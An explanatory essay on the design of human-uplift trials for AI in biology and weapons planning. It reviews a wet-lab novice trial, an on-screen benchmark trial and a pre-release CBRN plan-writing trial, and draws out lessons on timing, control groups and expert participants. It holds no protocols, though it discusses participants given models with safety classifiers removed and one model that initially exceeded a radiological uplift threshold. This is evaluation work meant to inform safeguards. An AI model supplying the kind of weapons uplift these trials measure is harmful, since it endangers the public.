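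*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model a virology workflow. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models without their safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

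Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

So few participants finished that two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

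The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Because so few people had finished the workflow, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but the data are also compatible with no help.

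The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who reach a late step have usually passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead on many steps.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters. Their median prediction was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Those with strong forecasting records came closest, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the rate.

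### The on-screen trial

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

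Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without it, which the paper reports as being 4.16 times as accurate. Without AI, novices were right about 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 4.2 to 19, or roughly 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large gain. On three of the four benchmarks with results from experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

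Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 61% alone, while novices with AI scored 42%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. Some participants found questions from that test posted online, which may have helped them.

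### How both results can hold

Information alone can be enough to answer a question correctly on screen. About 80% of the people who used AI in the on-screen trial reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, a person also has to carry out the instructions, often over several days, and notice when something goes wrong.

Suppose 20% of beginners can find good instructions for blowing a glass vase, and one in ten of those can follow them. AI raises the share who find good instructions to 60%, but it doesn't make anyone better at following them. A test of whether people find good instructions would show 20% against 60%, while a test of whether they finish a vase would show 2% against 6%. With 76 people in each group, that is an average of 1.5 vases against 4.6, and chance could easily hide the difference.

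In the laboratory trial, unlike in this example, the models often gave participants wrong instructions, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This finding comes from an analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The same analysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, the result from 2025 may not hold for current models, though a lack of manual skill would be a more lasting obstacle.

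Hong and colleagues also found that the AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the right ones. Novices may not have known how to get the most from the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

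### Why one score at the end misleads

In both trials, the size of the effect depends partly on when the researchers measured it. Suppose the people in two groups each look for the same ten facts about lighthouses and, for simplicity, everyone in a group progresses at the same rate. After t hours, each person with AI has found 10(1 − e^(−t/2)) facts, and each person with only the internet has found 10(1 − e^(−t/5)). The researchers count anyone who has found eight facts as successful.

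| Time allowed | Facts found with AI | Facts found with the internet | Who succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6.3 | 3.3 | Nobody |
| 5 hours | 9.2 | 6.3 | Everyone with AI |
| 20 hours | 10.0 | 9.8 | Everyone |

A trial that reported only whether participants succeeded would find no effect after 2 hours, a complete effect after 5 and no effect after 20. Reporting the number of facts found would help, but the AI group's lead would still depend on the time limit (3.0 facts after 2 hours, 0.2 after 20). The time needed is a steadier measure in this example, because people with AI reach any given number of facts in 40% of the time the others take.

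The laboratory trial seems to have had the same problem as the two-hour test. The full workflow was too hard for nearly everyone to finish in the time allowed, so the completion rate could show little about AI's effect. But the researchers also recorded when each person finished each task, which showed six days saved in cell culture that a final score would not have shown.

Curves can also cross. If AI finds the easy facts quickly but always misses two obscure ones, its curve might be 8(1 − e^(−t/2)). The AI group would then lead for about seven and a half hours and fall behind after that. The hazardous fact that is hardest to discover may be the most dangerous, so an early lead on the easy ones could greatly overstate the uplift.

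In the on-screen trial, people recorded their best answer at regular intervals. The scores of those with AI improved over time on most benchmarks, while the internet group's scores hardly changed. Unlike in the lighthouse example, the internet group was not catching up, so more time within these limits would have increased the measured uplift. Zhang and colleagues could see this only because they collected answers before the end of the trial.

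The right time limit depends on whom the trial is meant to represent. Someone with months to spend may reach the flat part of the curve without AI, while someone who would give up after a weekend may not. Researchers can report results at several time limits to cover both, but they should name the main one in advance so that they can't pick the one with the most convincing result.

### A later trial with a pre-release model

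*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which Amazon used to test a model before release. The 527 participants, who were not experts, wrote but did not carry out plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

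One group worked with the model from the start, and another worked only with the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

The researchers counted uplift as material only if some score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, for both creating and revising. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added training and filters aimed at the problem. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

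Experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 19% to 69% of the sampled cases, depending on the domain. All four domains passed the study's threshold on this measure, but only one showed material uplift. A model can therefore write very good instructions without improving people's plans much beyond what they manage with a search engine, and developers who test only the model's answers would miss this.

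Nobody in the trial revised a plan without the model, so the comparison between the first and second day also includes the benefit of a second day's work. On the lighthouse curves, a researcher with only the internet would go from 3.3 facts after two hours to 5.5 after four. If that researcher received AI for the second two hours, a before-and-after comparison would credit AI with progress they would have made anyway. Adding a fourth group that revised without AI would solve this.

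Requiring uplift in both comparisons limits this problem, because the groups that created plans worked for the same length of time. But a model could then help people a great deal with creating a plan and still pass if it didn't help them revise one. This could happen in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one domain.

Strict standards of evidence have a similar drawback. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This reduces false discoveries but makes a small trial even more likely to miss a real danger. The guidelines also recommend estimating the size of an effect with a range of uncertainty. The upper end of that range is more useful to a developer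 deciding on safeguards than whether the result was significant. For the laboratory trial, the upper end was a 2.6-fold increase on a typical task.

### What the comparison group may use

Search engines now show AI-written answers above the ordinary results, so "internet only" is no longer a clear instruction. In the laboratory trial, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including these answers, on the participants' devices and on the network. In the on-screen trial, participants had to choose a view of the search results without AI answers. That rule depends more on trust, although most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who had little reason to cheat.

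Trials usually lose some of their measured effect if the comparison group uses AI secretly. If a share c of that group uses it and benefits as much as everyone else, then

measured difference = true difference × (1 − c)

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Even if all four had benefited fully, the measured difference between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5%. If a quarter of the group had cheated and benefited fully, it would have shrunk by a quarter. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies and reports their remedies for cheating, such as restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end for anyone who broke the rules.

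A harder choice is whether to give the comparison group older AI models. Comparing with a group that has no AI measures AI's total contribution, while comparing with a group that has the models already on the market measures what a new release would add, which is often what a developer needs to know. But one of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point keeps moving and hides how much capabilities have grown. If five successive models each made people 1.2 times as productive as the one before, every release would look like a small step, but together they would multiply productivity by about 2.5. Developers could avoid this by using two comparison groups, one without AI and one with the previous models.

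The AI can also change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, the AI group received GPT-5 six weeks after the start and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. This was realistic and affected everyone in that group at the same time, so the comparison between groups is still fair. But the result describes a changing set of models rather than any single model. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model the expert's team was about to study had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the old version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version until the trial ends.

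### Measuring the search itself

None of these trials isolates what a search agent adds. Participants in the on-screen trial could use one, Gemini Deep Research, but only once an hour and alongside many other models. A trial that measures how much an agent's searching contributes to uplift needs several features that the published ones have only in part.

| Feature | Laboratory trial | On-screen trial | Trial of written plans |
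|---|---|---|---|
| Results at several times | Yes, for each task | Yes, at regular intervals | Second day for one group only |
| AI working alone | No | Yes, but mostly from a single prompt | No |
| Rule on AI for the comparison group | All known AI tools blocked | AI banned, including in search results | A traditional search engine |
| Record of what people asked | Searches and chats | Requests to the models | Chats with the model |
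| Finding information separated from using it | Partly, through intermediate steps | On one benchmark, imperfectly | No |

On one benchmark in the on-screen trial, participants received the key scientific paper at the start. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had helped on other benchmarks mainly by finding the right material, so its advantage disappeared when everyone already had it. This is plausible, but the test can't settle the question because the models had not been given the paper and the researchers had accidentally left out part of this benchmark's instructions.

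A cleaner version would give half of each group a folder of good sources. Suppose people answer questions about lighthouses with these results:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No folder | 30% correct | 60% correct |
| Folder of sources | 65% correct | 70% correct |

AI adds 30 percentage points without the folder and 5 with it, so about 25 of the 30 points seem to come from finding the sources. If AI had added 30 points in both rows, it would have been helping people understand and apply what they read. The difference matters for the limits discussed earlier because a cap on queries can reduce help with finding sources but does little about the help a model gives someone who already has them.

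Running the agent alone would show how much of its ability people fail to use. If it finds nine lighthouse facts and people with the same agent report only six, the people limit the result. Uplift could then rise without a new model, as users gain experience or someone builds a better interface. In the on-screen trial, models often outperformed the people using them, so the measured uplift was probably below what the same models could have given more skilled users.

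An agent working alone is also much cheaper to retest. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that they can't simply rerun a human trial on the next model, because they would have to recruit new people. Researchers could run the agent on the same questions after every release and repeat the human trial only when the agent's score had risen a lot. This wouldn't work for manual tasks, which an agent can't do without laboratory equipment.

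Researchers could connect these trials to foraging theory by recording the time and content of each query. They could then draw a gain curve for every participant and see whether people with AI find more per query, stop sooner or avoid useless sources. They could also tell whether the yield per query falls as steeply for people using agents as it does for agents alone. In the laboratory trial, the researchers could analyze wrong advice only because they had kept the chats.

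### Running trials often enough

One of the people who ran the laboratory trial drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The most practical lesson is that a careful trial can take many weeks, but companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial. The essay therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quicker tests that developers use for each model are still a good guide.

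This works only if a developer can still act on a late result. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall an open-weight model. A trial that finishes three months after an open-weight release is too late, so developers would need the evidence before then.

Skilled staff are scarcer than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of focused work. Confidentiality also makes it harder for new teams to learn from old trials. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, three were not expected to be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

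METR's essay also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, because people take time to learn to use it and others later build tools on top of it. It recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good safeguards take months to build. The Amazon trial supports this advice, because its model needed new training and filters before release. If Amazon had tested the model only after releasing it, people could have used the unprotected version in the meantime.

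No one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with models from 2026. After learning the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7% of people with AI would complete the workflow in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these modest forecasts before the later analysis found that newer models give more accurate advice. Their forecasts for the first trial had been much too high.

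### Whether novices are the wrong people to study

Some biosecurity researchers object that these trials should not focus on novices. An expert knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a better model first. A trained biologist might have spotted much of the wrong advice that misled many novices in the laboratory trial. Some past attackers had scientific training, and if developers wait until novices succeed in a laboratory, they may learn of the danger years after people with some training have begun to benefit from the models.

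To predict where AI will produce extra successes, we need to know each group's size, the uplift it receives, and how often its members succeed without AI. The usual reply, that there are far more novices than experts, addresses only the first of these. Suppose 10,000 amateurs and 100 professional historians enter a competition on lighthouse history, and anyone who gets every question right wins a prize. AI doubles everyone's chances, from 0.1% to 0.2% for amateurs and from 10% to 20% for professionals. Each group then produces ten more winners, even though there are 100 times as many amateurs.

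The laboratory trial provided that number for novices, which experts had disagreed about widely. The number for experts is still missing and will be harder to obtain. Novices are roughly interchangeable, but a group of biologists may include both new graduates and people with decades of experience. Success is also hard to define in research that nobody has done before. METR acknowledges these problems in its essay but argues that researchers should start piloting trials with experts now.

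The trials also differ in whom they count as novices. Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, half of them in biology-related fields, and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For its chemical and biological tests, the Amazon trial required at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone with a degree in the field. All participants were volunteers, and a paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

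Researchers could reduce the effect of differences in skill between experts by comparing each person with themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten participants without a science background. Each biologist would do one harmless task with AI and a similar one without it, and half would start with AI. This design can underestimate uplift, because people who start with AI may learn something from it that helps them with the second task. Researchers could check for this by comparing only the first task each person did, though they would then need more people.
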